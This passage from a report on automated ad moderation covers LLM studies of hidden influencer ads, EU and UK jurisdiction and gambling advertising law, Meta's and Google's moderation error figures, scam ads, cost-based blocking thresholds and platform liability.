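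The two better models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, reached F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.93. (F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.) A much simpler program that counted words and word pairs reached 0.88. On 95 posts that had divided the human experts or left them unsure, the language models' scores fell by more than ten points and the simple program's fell by more than thirty, so the language models were most useful on the difficult posts.

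Adding the law to the prompt did not make the verdicts more accurate. Gemini's scores hardly changed. GPT-5 nano's precision rose from 0.94 to 0.95 with the full text and notes, but its recall fell from 0.91 to 0.86. Gui and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on promotional language and other signs they learned in training, and don't simply read and apply the code.

If that is right, it weakens one of the main attractions of policy-as-prompt. A platform could edit the rule in its prompt and receive explanations that cite the new text, while the model's verdicts still followed the patterns it already associated with ads. The study did not test this directly, but a platform could do so by reversing one rule in the prompt and checking whether the right verdicts change.

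The legal text did improve the explanations. Two assistants with legal training looked for seven kinds of error in explanations for 60 of the posts. The table shows the share of explanations with each error.

| Error | Names of codes only (Gemini / GPT) | Full text and notes (Gemini / GPT) | All prompts and both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal citation | 81.4% / 78.6% | 2.9% / 1.4% | 28.6% |
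| Unclear citation | 25.7% / 35.7% | 4.3% / 31.4% | 20.7% |
| Cited rule misinterpreted | 17.1% / 2.9% | 7.1% / 7.1% | 8.6% |
| Wrong feature taken as a sign of advertising | 10.0% / 2.9% | 10.0% / 4.3% | 7.4% |
| Invented citation | 5.7% / 7.1% | 0% / 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Invented content in the post | 2.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 0% | 2.4% |
| Reasoning contradicts the verdict | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.2% |

With the full text, the models almost always cited a rule and rarely invented one. The assistants also found the explanations more helpful, raising their average rating from about 3.3 to more than 4 out of 5. But GPT-5 nano misinterpreted rules more often once it had the text, perhaps because it had more rules to cite. Mistaken signs of advertising were most common for hidden ads, reaching 28.6%.

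These percentages are approximate. The assistants agreed in 89% of comparisons on the posts they both assessed, but most errors are rare, so they would often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A senior legal scholar on the team also read four explanations that models had written with the full text and notes, and compared their quality to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student". The models mentioned the right article of the code but didn't work through its several conditions for a message to count as advertising, and they sometimes discussed articles irrelevant to the post. The scholar pointed out that some conditions, such as the relationship between the influencer and the brand, can't be assessed from the post.

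Larger models from late 2026 would probably write better explanations than these two did. They still wouldn't be able to tell from the ad whether a make-up artist who tags four cosmetics brands has a contract with any of them.

### Hidden ads on RedNote

Models did much worse on a similar task in China. In *CHASM*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,992 posts from the social network RedNote, with their images and comments, and found that 612 (12.3%) were covert ads. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models without special training, with an F1 score of 0.597. It caught 83.6% of the covert ads, but fewer than half of the posts it flagged were covert ads.

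The difference from the Dutch results may come largely from the share of ads in each dataset. Ads made up 63% of the Dutch posts. At its best, Gemini caught 93% of those ads and wrongly flagged about 14% of the ordinary posts. If 12.3% of the posts had been ads, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 49%, close to GPT-4o's 46% on RedNote. The studies also differ in language, the models tested and whether the models saw images, so this calculation doesn't prove that the tasks were equally hard.

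As in the Dutch study, more detailed criteria in the prompt did not help. Training on labelled posts improved a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 0.421 to 0.756. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may need less training to reach that level.

The trained model's most common mistake was to overlook a clue, usually in the comments, such as a link to a shop or an invitation to send a private message. Zheng and colleagues point out that a post's correct label can change as people comment on it. For example, a platform may approve a post about a face cream, and its author may later reply to a question in the comments with a link to buy it.

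## Which country's law applies, and is it in force?

The legal classification of a post can depend on its comments and on the viewer's location. Before a model can judge an ad, the platform has to decide which country's rules to put in the prompt and check that they are in force. The encoded gambling rules for Milan, Manchester and Amsterdam apply each country's law to the ads shown there. That approach works for gambling but is too simple for many other online ads in the EU.

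### Four links between an ad and a country

A country's law can apply to an ad because the advertiser has its business there (establishment), because the advertiser aimed the campaign there (targeting), or because the person who sees the ad is there. The ad's language is usually treated as evidence of targeting and rarely determines which law applies on its own.

These links often lead to different countries. A company in Malta can write an ad in German, aim it at people who live in Austria and reach a Viennese spending the week in Rome. The platform knows the targeting settings before the ad runs, but it learns each viewer's location only when it is about to show the ad.

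### The country-of-origin principle

Under Article 3 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that provides an online service follows the law of the member state where it is established. Other member states may not restrict the service for reasons within the "coordinated field", which includes rules on online advertising. This country-of-origin principle lets a small business check one country's law instead of 27.

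The directive's annex exempts some subjects entirely, such as copyright and whether a company may send unsolicited marketing emails. Otherwise, a country that wants to act against a service from elsewhere in the EU must meet these conditions:

- It is protecting public policy, public health, public security or consumers.
- It acts against a particular service that harms one of these interests or puts it at serious risk.
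- The measure is proportionate.
- It has first asked the home country to act, without success, and has told the home country and the Commission what it intends to do. In urgent cases it may act first and notify them afterwards.

A general law doesn't fit easily into this exception. Italy required booking platforms and search engines, including Airbnb, Google, Amazon and Expedia, to join a register, report information and pay a contribution. *Advocate General Szpunar* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) summarises an opinion on these duties by an Advocate General, who proposes a decision to the judges before they rule. He concluded that a member state cannot impose "general and abstract obligations" on an online provider from another member state, and the Court agreed in May 2024. Because Expedia is established in the United States, it objected only to the duty to supply information.

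Suppose a Belgian online wine shop shows French users an ad with a picture of friends dancing on a beach, which Belgian law allows. The Loi Evin forbids the picture, but it is a general law. Under the Court's reasoning, France probably could not rely on that law alone and would have to act against this particular shop, after first asking Belgium to do so. A platform that applied French law to every ad shown in France might therefore block a lawful ad.

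The principle matters less where one EU regulation has replaced national rules. For example, the orange drink's vitamin claim has to match the same list in Brussels and Paris.

### Why a Maltese licence is not enough for gambling

The E-Commerce Directive excludes gambling with a monetary stake, including lotteries and betting, so a casino can't rely on the country-of-origin principle. An Advocate General reached the same conclusion in an opinion that the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised in an April 2026 press release. A Maltese licence is in principle valid only in Malta and in member states that choose to recognise it. The same service can therefore be lawful under Maltese law and unlawful elsewhere, which does not in itself breach EU law.

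Gambling companies still benefit from the freedom to provide services under the EU treaties, so a country has to justify its restrictions on them. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, doesn't exclude gambling, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object*. The European Lotteries, an association of lottery operators, wants legislators to add an exclusion.

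### Tests based on targeting

British financial law covers promotions from abroad that are capable of having an effect in the UK, but exempts those directed only at people elsewhere. An advertiser can support its claim to the exemption with a notice that people in the UK should not act on the ad, and with procedures for turning them away. British gambling law is broader because it also covers online material that people in Great Britain are likely to access, whatever the advertiser intended.

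The EU's political advertising law applies to ads distributed in the EU and to ads directed at EU citizens, wherever the publisher is based. The law could therefore cover an ad aimed at Polish voters living in London, and a platform that blocks political ads only by the viewer's location would miss it.

The Court of Justice listed signs of targeting in 2010, in a judgment that covered a dispute between an Austrian hotel and a German guest over an unpaid bill. The issue was which country's courts could hear such a case, but the signs are useful for ads too. They include paying a search engine to reach customers in another country and giving a telephone number with an international code. Language and currency count only if they differ from those normally used in the trader's own country, so neither helped in the hotel case. A website does not target people in another country merely because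 they can open it.

The law that applies to a claim for damages may depend on yet another factor, where the player lives. Digital Policy Alert records the Court's judgment of 15 January 2026 in *Wunner*, on the liability of an unlicensed online gambling provider. According to TAG Alliances' *The Long and Winding Road for the Maltese Gaming Industry*, consumers may rely on the law of their own country when suing the directors of such a company. The company's targeting settings would not protect the directors from such a claim.

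### One casino ad for German speakers

Suppose a casino established in Malta has Maltese and German licences but no Austrian one. At 10 pm it shows an ad in German for 20 free spins. The campaign targets people who live in Germany, Austria or South Tyrol, an Italian province where German is an official language.

Germany bans online ads for virtual slot machines between 6 am and 9 pm, so this ad runs at a permitted time. Austria requires an Austrian licence, and Italy's ban applies in South Tyrol. The table assumes that the ad meets every other Maltese and German rule.

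| Link that decides | At home in Munich | At home in Vienna | At home in Bolzano | Munich resident on holiday in Bolzano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser's establishment (Malta) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Targeted place of residence | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Viewer's location | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Language, taken as a sign of Germany | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

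The advertiser's country of establishment is the wrong test for gambling ads because the country-of-origin principle doesn't cover gambling. Language doesn't identify the country either, since German is spoken in Munich, Vienna and Bolzano. That leaves the user's residence and location, which differ only for someone on holiday. A cautious platform would check the law of both places and show the ad only if both allow it.

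Ads targeted at one country can also reach people in another. Google Ads lets advertisers reach people who have shown interest in a place as well as people who are there, so a campaign for Germany could reach someone in Bolzano, Italy, who is planning a trip to Munich.

If the Maltese company sold online language courses instead, the platform should first check the law of Malta, where the company is established. It should then check whether Austria or Italy has taken a valid measure against that particular company.

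### Three ways to combine national rules

A platform could apply the strictest rule to everyone. Suppose the casino's campaign would get a million views, 700,000 of them in Germany, 250,000 in Austria and 50,000 in Italy. Applying the Italian ban everywhere would prevent all the unlawful views, but also 700,000 lawful ones.

Rules also can't always be ranked by strictness. For example, the British crypto warning and the EU declaration for token offers are different texts, and neither replaces the other. A small ad might not have room for both, and if it did, each audience would read a statement that its own law doesn't require.

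Applying each country's rules to its own viewers would keep the 700,000 German views. But the platform would need reliable data on where viewers are. If it wrongly placed 2% of the Austrian and Italian viewers in Germany, the casino would get 6,000 unlawful views. The platform would also have to maintain rules for every country, and sometimes for part of one, such as Northern Ireland.

Excluding Austria and Italy from all gambling campaigns is simpler and gives the same result for this casino. But it would also block an operator with an Austrian licence, and the Italian lotteries that the ban exempts. Google excludes countries this way by leaving them off its list for online gambling ads.

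For gambling, applying each country's rules to its own viewers blocks the fewest lawful ads. Exclusion makes sense where the platform cannot reliably check licences or exceptions. Applying the strictest rule is most useful for individual viewers whose location is uncertain, such as someone whose phone switches between networks near a border.

### When a rule starts and stops applying

A law can have several start dates. Italy's gambling ad ban took effect on 14 July 2018 but did not cover sponsorship until 1 January 2019. Advertising contracts already running in July 2018 could continue under the old rules until they expired, for at most a year. The encoded record IT-1 gives only the 2018 date, so a platform relying on it would have wrongly blocked an ad that ran that September under an older contract. To apply the transition rule, the platform also needs the contract's date.

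Coding a bill before parliament passes it is also risky. Goodman reported in November 2026 that the Bulgarian bills would scrap affiliate licensing, but the law passed on 8 December contains an exception for affiliates. A platform that had deleted its affiliate rule in November would have had 24 days to restore it before the law took effect.

Guidance can change while the statute stays the same. In June 2026 the licensing agency ADM reminded online licensees of AGCOM's limits on describing bonuses (SBC News, 2026). AGCOM (2026) has since issued guidance on responsible-gambling campaigns to accompany its 2019 guidelines, and states that the new document introduces no obligations or prohibitions. A platform should store such texts as interpretations of the ban, separate from binding rules. It should keep AGCOM's October proposal on betting companies' news brands separate from both, because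 that proposal may never take effect.

Old rules can still matter after a country replaces them. ECIJA's *Case CJEU C-440/23 on cross* (2026) describes a player in Germany who played online slots and bet on lotteries with two Maltese operators between June 2019 and July 2021. Germany banned these games and bets for most of that period and later introduced licensing. In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union found that EU law does not prevent courts from recognising the old ban's consequences, including claims to recover lost stakes. To resolve a 2026 dispute about a 2020 ad, a platform needs the rule as it stood in 2020, so it should never overwrite an old record.

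Authorities may also have promised not to enforce a rule. The *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-530/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) concerns Tipico, a Maltese betting company that took bets in Germany without the required licence. The Advocate General thinks such a company may have to refund players' stakes, but should not have to if a defective procedure prevented it from getting a licence and the authorities had assured it that they would not enforce the requirement in the meantime. A reviewer who checked only the rule's start date would miss that assurance.

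### LeoVegas and the missing notification

A rule can also be unenforceable because of how a country adopted it. Under EU Directive 2015/1535, a member state must send a draft "technical regulation" to the Commission and normally wait three months before adopting it, during which the Commission and other member states can object. "Technical regulation" covers rules aimed specifically at online services as well as technical standards for products.

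The Court of Justice established in 1996 that if a member state skips this step, its courts must refuse to apply the rule against private parties. The rule stays on the statute book, so a program that reads only the statute would still treat it as valid.

Lithuania's regulator fined the gambling company Unigames €12,700 in 2022 under a ban on encouraging people to gamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2025) concerned an amendment that had widened the ban without notification. Unnotified changes like this are unenforceable against gambling providers, as Focus Gaming News' *EGBA welcomes EU Court of Justice statement on European gambling law* explains. Before the judgment, Lithuania had notified further advertising restrictions. In its reply to Malta's comments, it compared gambling with alcohol and tobacco (European Commission, *Forwarding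 of the response of the Member State notifying a draft*, 2024).

LeoVegas, a gambling company based in Malta, has used the same argument against Italy for eight years. In 2018 it complained that Italy had not followed the notification procedure (SBC News, 2018). AGCOM later fined it €50,000 for advertising casino games and slot machines on the satellite channel Sky 237. Vixio's *Top EU Court To Rule On Italian Ad Fines* (2025) reports that LeoVegas had an Italian concession, or licence, for online gambling. SBC News' *Italy defers LeoVegas Dignity Decree challenge to the ECJ* reports that the company also said it had agreed the ads before the ban applied to them.

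LeoVegas lost in the regional administrative court and appealed to Italy's Council of State, which referred the case to the Court of Justice in 2025. Dipartimento per gli Affari Europei's *Ricognizione delle cause pregiudiziali italiane* (2025), an Italian government list of such cases, describes a matching reference, C-194/25. The Council of State asks whether the ban is a technical rule that Italy had to notify, and whether a national court must disapply it if Italy did not. It also asks whether the directive still covers the ban when ads for online gambling appear on television. This is uncertain because the directive concerns services that people request individually, whereas a television channel sends everyone the same programme. Another question is whether such a broad ban is proportionate and respects legitimate expectations.

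On 19 November 2026, an Advocate General concluded that Italy's gambling advertising ban was a technical rule that Italy had to notify to the EU, but that EU law does not prohibit such a ban (Tupikova, 2026, *Italy's Gambling Ad Ban Needed EU Notification, AG Says*). The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not yet ruled in early December.

If the Court agrees, LeoVegas would have a strong case for escaping its fine, and other gambling companies could make the same argument. The judgment might affect only online gambling, leaving the ban enforceable against posters for betting shops. Italy could notify a new version of the ban and adopt it after the waiting period. The casino's ad in Milan could then go from forbidden to effectively permitted after the judgment, and back to forbidden under the new version. Until the Court rules, a platform has good reason to keep blocking the ad, because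 AGCOM can still try to enforce the ban.

The Bulgarian law could raise a similar question. A three-month wait after the government's October notification would normally end in January 2027, but parliament passed the law in December. If the waiting period covered the final version and no urgency exception applied, a casino could argue that Bulgaria had adopted the law too early.

Notifying the Commission of a law doesn't prove that the law complies with EU law. The European Gaming and Betting Association, an industry group, complained that the Commission had not been scrutinising notifications consistently, according to SBC News (2025). A platform can record that a country notified its law, but it should not treat this as approval.

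### What a rule record needs

The earlier record for Italy had fields for the country, start date and source clause. A fuller version for December 2026 would look like this:

| Field | Entry for Italy's gambling ad ban |
|---|---|
| Territory | Italy |
| Link used | Viewer's location or targeting of people in Italy |
| Country-of-origin principle | Does not apply to gambling |
| Source and type | Decree-law 87/2018, art. 9 (binding statute) |
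| Interpretation | AGCOM guidelines of 2019, with later guidance stored separately |
| Applies from | 14 July 2018; sponsorship from 1 January 2019 |
| Transition | Existing advertising contracts, until expiry or 14 July 2019 at the latest |
| Applies until | No end date |
| EU notification | Required, in the Advocate General's view; LeoVegas says Italy did not follow the procedure |
| Status | On the statute book; challenge pending at the Court of Justice |
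| Possible scope of the challenge | Online gambling, including its ads on television |
| Check again | When the Court rules or Italy amends the ban |
| Version history | Each earlier entry, with the date when the platform changed it |

The version history has to keep the dates when a rule applied separate from the dates when the platform recorded it, because the Court's interpretations normally apply to past events as well as future ones. A judgment in 2027 could establish that AGCOM was never entitled to enforce the ban against certain ads, including ads that a platform rejected in 2026. The platform would then correct the rule for the earlier period but keep the old entry to show which rule its reviewers had when they rejected the ads.

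## Which mistakes are made, and which cost more?

Even a platform that applies the right country's current rules will reject some lawful ads and let some unlawful ones run. Meta has made many errors of both kinds with political ads. Outside politics, much of the public evidence on wrongful blocks concerns women's health, and much of the evidence on missed violations concerns investment scams.

### Rejected ads for women's health

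Meta rejected an ad for breast cancer screening that included a picture of a woman's back, according to AdExchanger's *The taboo of women's health care advertising complicates access to treatment*. Giddy's *Facebook Blocks Women's Health Ads, an Investigation Reveals* reports that Facebook accepted an ad showing a partly nude couple with the line "Get hard or your money back" but barred a Joylux ad as adult content. The ad from Joylux, a brand for menopausal women, showed a fully clothed woman running.

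The Center for Intimacy Justice, an American advocacy group, has tried to find out how common such rejections are. Its January 2022 report covered 60 businesses in fields such as menopause, fertility and pelvic pain, and Facebook had rejected ads from all of them, according to Campaign India's *Facebook censors women's health ads, report finds*. The Center also ran a survey with Origin, a pelvic-floor therapy startup. Marketing-Interactive reports that the survey went out by email and through LinkedIn networks of women's health founders, and that 42 of the 44 companies that took part had tried to advertise with Meta. Half reported that Facebook had suspended their whole account, at least temporarily. Facebook most often cited its adult products policy when rejecting ads, according to Marketing Brew (2022).

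Meta replied that it welcomed ads for sexual wellness products but prohibited nudity and had specific rules on how companies could market them. Later in 2022 it rewrote its policy to explicitly allow ads for sexual and reproductive health if they targeted adults and did not focus on sexual pleasure.

Complaints continued after the rewrite. In 2025 the Center published a survey of 159 charities, companies, influencers and sex coaches. More than half said that platforms had rejected, hidden or age-restricted their ads, according to heise online's *Digital censorship of intimate health*. Context's *Google, Meta, others accused of blocking health content* adds that Google had rejected ads from nearly 70% of respondents and Meta had removed posts from more than 60%. The Center found that platforms were more likely to treat content as sexually explicit if it contained words such as "breast" or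 "vagina", which a clinic can hardly avoid.

These surveys are good evidence that such errors happen but poor evidence of how often. Companies chose whether to answer, and those with rejected ads had more reason to. The surveys also count companies rather than ads, so a company that lost one ad out of 500 counts the same as one that lost them all.

Some of the rejections may have applied the platform's policy correctly, as when Meta rejects an ad for a legal sex toy. Better software would not help that advertiser, but it could help Joylux, whose ad showing a running woman seems to comply with both the law and the policy.

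### What the EU's removal figures can show

Researchers need to count ads to estimate an error rate. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to send the EU a "statement of reasons" for each decision to remove or restrict content. In a recent six-month period, 367 platforms submitted 3.8 billion of these to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. The database classes 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

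We can infer very little about ads from this. Maynard points out in *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* that a few marketplaces dominate the total, and that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) lists text, video and products among the database's content types, but not ads.

The automated share is unreliable too. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram marked no database entries as fully automated, although Meta reported using automation extensively. For ads on YouTube, the database and Google's report showed similar numbers of removals and restrictions, about 49 million and 48 million, but very different automated shares.

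Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) has more useful figures. It covers ads and commercial listings on Facebook and Instagram in the EU from January to June 2025.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Automated | Complaints | Restored after a complaint | Restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and healthcare products | 2,475,374 | 99.7% | 20,357 | 2,080 | 10% |
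| Restricted goods and services | 2,478,668 | 87% | 128,444 | 13,822 | 11% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 881,658 | 92% | 26,472 | 7,563 | 29% |
| Fraud and deception | 451,570 | 61% | 207,141 | 33,051 | 16% |
| All reasons | 10,673,718 | 81% | 952,771 | 223,858 | 23% |

Meta restored 23% of contested items, but only 2% of everything it removed. Neither figure measures how often it removed ads wrongly, because advertisers don't contest removals at random. They contested almost half of the removals for fraud but fewer than one in 100 medical removals. A fraudster loses nothing by contesting a removal, while a clinic may find it easier to rewrite the ad. If every uncontested medical removal was correct, Meta made about 2,000 errors in that category. If uncontested medical removals were wrong as often as contested ones, it made about 250,000.

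Google reports that human reviewers overturned 0.17% of its fully automated decisions on EU advertisers' ads in the same six months. Such a low rate can mislead, as the Google Shopping figures in Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) show. Google overturned fewer than 0.05% of all its automated decisions there, but 71% of the ones that sellers appealed and Google finished reviewing. Trujillo and colleagues record that Google later gave a precision of 96.27% for YouTube ads. If that applied to all 49 million decisions in the database, about 1.8 million would have been wrong.

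People who report an ad succeed much less often than advertisers who contest a removal. Meta received 306,193 complaints from Facebook users that it had left up an ad or commercial listing, and it removed 803 items, or about 0.3%. Many of those complaints may have concerned lawful ads that someone disliked. Expert reports succeed more often. Debunk.org is a "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise under EU law. SecurityBrief UK reports that it flagged 26,255 Facebook pages in 2025, mostly for fraud, unlicensed gambling and deceptive medical products, and that 99.8% were taken down.

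None of these figures shows how many of the removed ads were lawful. Platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in early 2025 on their own terms (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026). Outsiders can't check the removed ads, because when a platform removes an illegal ad, its public ad archive gives the reason but leaves out the ad's content (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025).

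### Scam ads that Meta let through

Some of the best evidence on the violations Meta missed comes from internal documents that Reuters obtained and described in articles in late 2025. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, from The Pulitzer Prizes, reproduces those articles.

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products, would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud every day.

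Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give the corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but it may not mean there are fewer scam ads, since people may stop reporting them if nothing happens when they do.

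Some of the missed scams complied with Meta's written rules, so a classifier that applied those rules perfectly would also have missed them. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples, its staff concluded that only 23% violated its policies. The others broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included ads for fake concert tickets and job offers from people posing as large technology companies.

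In other cases, Meta's systems had detected the problem. Meta gives special treatment to ads bought through its main Chinese agencies. If software flags one of these ads, it stays up until a person has checked it, which can take days. Meta calls this "mistake prevention", and it protects honest advertisers from wrongful blocks. But according to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

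In the first half of 2025, Meta also did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million. This limit covered revenue lost from blocking scams and from blocking honest ads by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

### Illegal financial ads in Britain

The FCA has found violations that Meta missed, without relying on the company's documents. In one week of November 2025, it counted 1,052 ads on Meta for currency trading and contracts for difference from unauthorised advertisers. According to Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026), 56% of these ads came from advertisers the FCA had already reported to Meta. Meta replied that it acted on the vast majority of reports within days.

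In April 2026, the FCA (2026) asked social media platforms to take down 120 accounts. It found 1,267 illegal financial ads on the Meta accounts among them, and these had reached at least 2.3 million British accounts. Firms or people already on the FCA's public Warning List had placed 66% of the ads.

Many of the errors in both counts had nothing to do with interpreting the law. Meta could have caught a large share of these ads by checking the advertiser's name against a list, at least where the advertiser had kept the same name. Neither count gives a recall figure, because both include only ads that the FCA found, and nobody outside Meta knows how many financial ads ran in total.

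A small experiment suggests that Meta can do more when the law gives it a reason to. A Reuters reporter submitted an ad in Britain and Australia that promised returns of 10% a week, and did not declare it as financial in either. The ad ran in Britain, where Meta did not yet risk a fine for paid scam ads. In Australia, where fines can reach A$50 million, Meta blocked it and asked for proof of authorisation. Meta attributed the difference to improvements in its Australian verification process. One ad in each country is weak evidence, but the result fits what the internal documents show about Meta's priorities.

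### When should a platform block an ad?

Suppose a system estimates that an ad has a probability *p* of being unlawful. Let C(block) be the cost of a wrongful block and C(miss) the cost of a missed violation. If the platform blocks the ad, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the ad was lawful, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(block). If the platform runs the ad, the expected cost is *p* × C(miss). Blocking is therefore cheaper when

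*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(block)

which is the same as

*p* > C(block) / (C(block) + C(miss))

If blocking a lawful ad is as bad as missing an unlawful one, the platform should block any ad that is more likely unlawful than lawful. If missing an unlawful ad is nine times as bad, the platform should block any ad with at least a 10% chance of being unlawful, even though nine out of ten ads at that threshold are lawful.

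The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 30% of the ads scored at 30% are unlawful. It also assumes that the platform can only block the ad or run it.

### What a 95% threshold implies

According to the documents Reuters obtained, Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems estimate at least a 95% probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. For the formula to give 95%, C(block) must be 19 times C(miss), because 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. A company that used the formula to set this threshold would be treating a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would ban none of them, so about 90 fraudsters and about ten honest businesses would keep their accounts.

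A ban is harsher than rejecting one ad, which justifies some extra caution. Meta also has a third option, which is to charge suspected fraudsters below the threshold more in its ad auctions. This makes their ads less profitable, and fewer people see them. Stone said that in tests of this surcharge, scam reports fell and revenue dropped slightly.

The surcharge changes the calculation because 95% now marks where a ban becomes better than a surcharge. Suppose the surcharge halves the harm a fraudster does and costs an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban. Banning an honest advertiser then costs 0.9 × C(block) more than surcharging it, and surcharging a fraudster costs 0.5 × C(miss) more than banning it. For the two options to break even at 95%, the first amount must be 19 times the second, so C(block) is about 10.6 times C(miss). On these invented figures, Meta would still be giving far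 more weight to the honest advertiser than to the fraudster's victims.

### Whose costs count?

The costs depend on who bears them. The table uses invented figures for an investment ad that might be a scam.

| Whose costs | Wrongful block | Missed violation | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advertiser | $5,000 in lost profit | $250, as scams make customers wary | 95% |
| Viewers | $500 in missed returns | $20,000 in stolen savings | 2% |
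| Platform | $1,200 in lost revenue and future business | $300 | 80% |
| Regulator that counts advertisers' and viewers' losses | $5,500 | $20,250 | 21% |

The platform's $300 loss is the $1,300 in expected fines and lost users minus the $1,000 it earns from selling the ad. If the fines and lost users cost it less than $1,000, it would make money from the scam and have no financial reason to block the ad, even if it were certain the ad was a scam.

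Meta's staff made a similar comparison in November 2024. They estimated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. In another document, they anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. By these estimates, fines alone gave Meta no financial reason to block the ads, but running them could still lose it users and honest advertisers.

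A regulator can change this by raising the platform's cost of a missed violation. Taiwan told Meta it would fine the company $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. If a regulator imposed that fine on one in 20 scam ads, it would add $9,000 to the platform's expected cost in the table and lower its threshold from 80% to 11%. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed all the company's profits in Taiwan, and Meta verified its advertisers there.

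Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads then fell by 96%. The ministry had also built its own AI system to scan Meta's ads, so verification may not explain the whole fall. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. But Meta's systems showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, which moved some of the harm there.

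The same figures help explain why platforms and regulators disagree about checking advertisers. One verification company quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser. If a $20 check would settle whether the investment ad was lawful, it would be worth paying for by the regulator in the table once the risk of a scam exceeded 0.1%, because 0.1% of $20,250 is about $20. The platform would need a risk of almost 7% to justify the same check. Meta decided against verifying all its advertisers after estimating that it would cost about $2 billion and that having to block some of them would lose it up to 4.8% of its revenue.

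### Why the threshold should differ by sector

A viewer can lose their savings to a fake investment firm, while a real firm whose ad is wrongly blocked can often show its authorisation and have the ad back online within days. If a missed violation does ten times as much harm as a wrongful block, the platform should block any ad with more than about a 9% chance of being a violation.

For the breast cancer screening ad, by contrast, a wrongful block is the worse mistake. It could lead some women to miss a screening, while the worst likely result of running the ad is that someone sees more of a woman's back than Meta's policy allows. A threshold of 95% is reasonable here, but an ad for a fake cancer cure needs a very low one. A platform may put both ads in its health category, so it should set thresholds by type of violation and not by product.

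If an advertiser's mistake is easy to correct, the platform may not need to block the ad. For example, if an ad for alcohol-free lager doesn't state the drink's strength, the platform can ask the advertiser to add it. A low threshold for flagging ads also does little damage if flagged ads keep running while a reviewer checks them, as in the ASA's alcohol trial.

In gambling, a licence check leaves little doubt about whether the operator may advertise, so the threshold for blocking an ad hardly affects that decision. The threshold matters more for the casino ad with the cartoon pirate, because a system can only estimate how much the ad appeals to children. The harm from failing to block a prohibited ad also depends on how many children would see it, so a network with many young users should set a lower threshold than one with few.

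## Who is liable when a rule is misapplied?

What a wrongful block or a missed violation costs a platform depends largely on who can fine or sue it afterwards.

The advertiser is the obvious defendant when an ad is unlawful, but victims and regulators also try to hold the platform liable. The people behind a fake investment firm may have disappeared by the time a victim notices the loss, while the platform has a known address and money to pay damages. In the EU, victims and regulators must first overcome the platform's hosting exemption.

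### The hosting exemption

A service that stores content for its users isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it removes the content quickly once it finds out. This rule began as Article 14 of the E-Commerce Directive and is now Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Someone who claims damages has slightly less to prove than a regulator that imposes a fine. Cowper-Coles and Mountain (2026) explain in *The hosting defence* that a platform can lose its protection against damages if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent, even if it didn't actually know about it.

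The liability exemption protects only neutral services. A platform loses it by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the content. Losing the exemption does not automatically make the platform liable, because national law decides that.

*Platform Responsibility in the European Union* discusses two early judgments on this distinction. In *Google France* (2010), sellers of imitation Louis Vuitton goods had bought search ads. The Court of Justice noted that Google set the order of the ads, partly according to payment, but held that charging for ads was not enough to make its role active, though helping to write them could be. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court added that a platform can't rely on the exemption for offers it has promoted or whose presentation it has optimised. A platform that rewrote rejected ads with a system like Tencent's would therefore struggle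 to claim that it was neutral about the new wording.

### Google and the gambling videos

In July 2022, AGCOM fined Google €750,000 over 630 videos on five YouTube channels that promoted gambling sites. The channels belonged to a creator called Spike (Szpunar, 2025, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). They also offered to pay viewers of any age for videos of their own winnings. Under Italy's gambling advertising ban, both the company that orders an ad and the owner of the site that shows it are liable, so AGCOM could fine Google directly.

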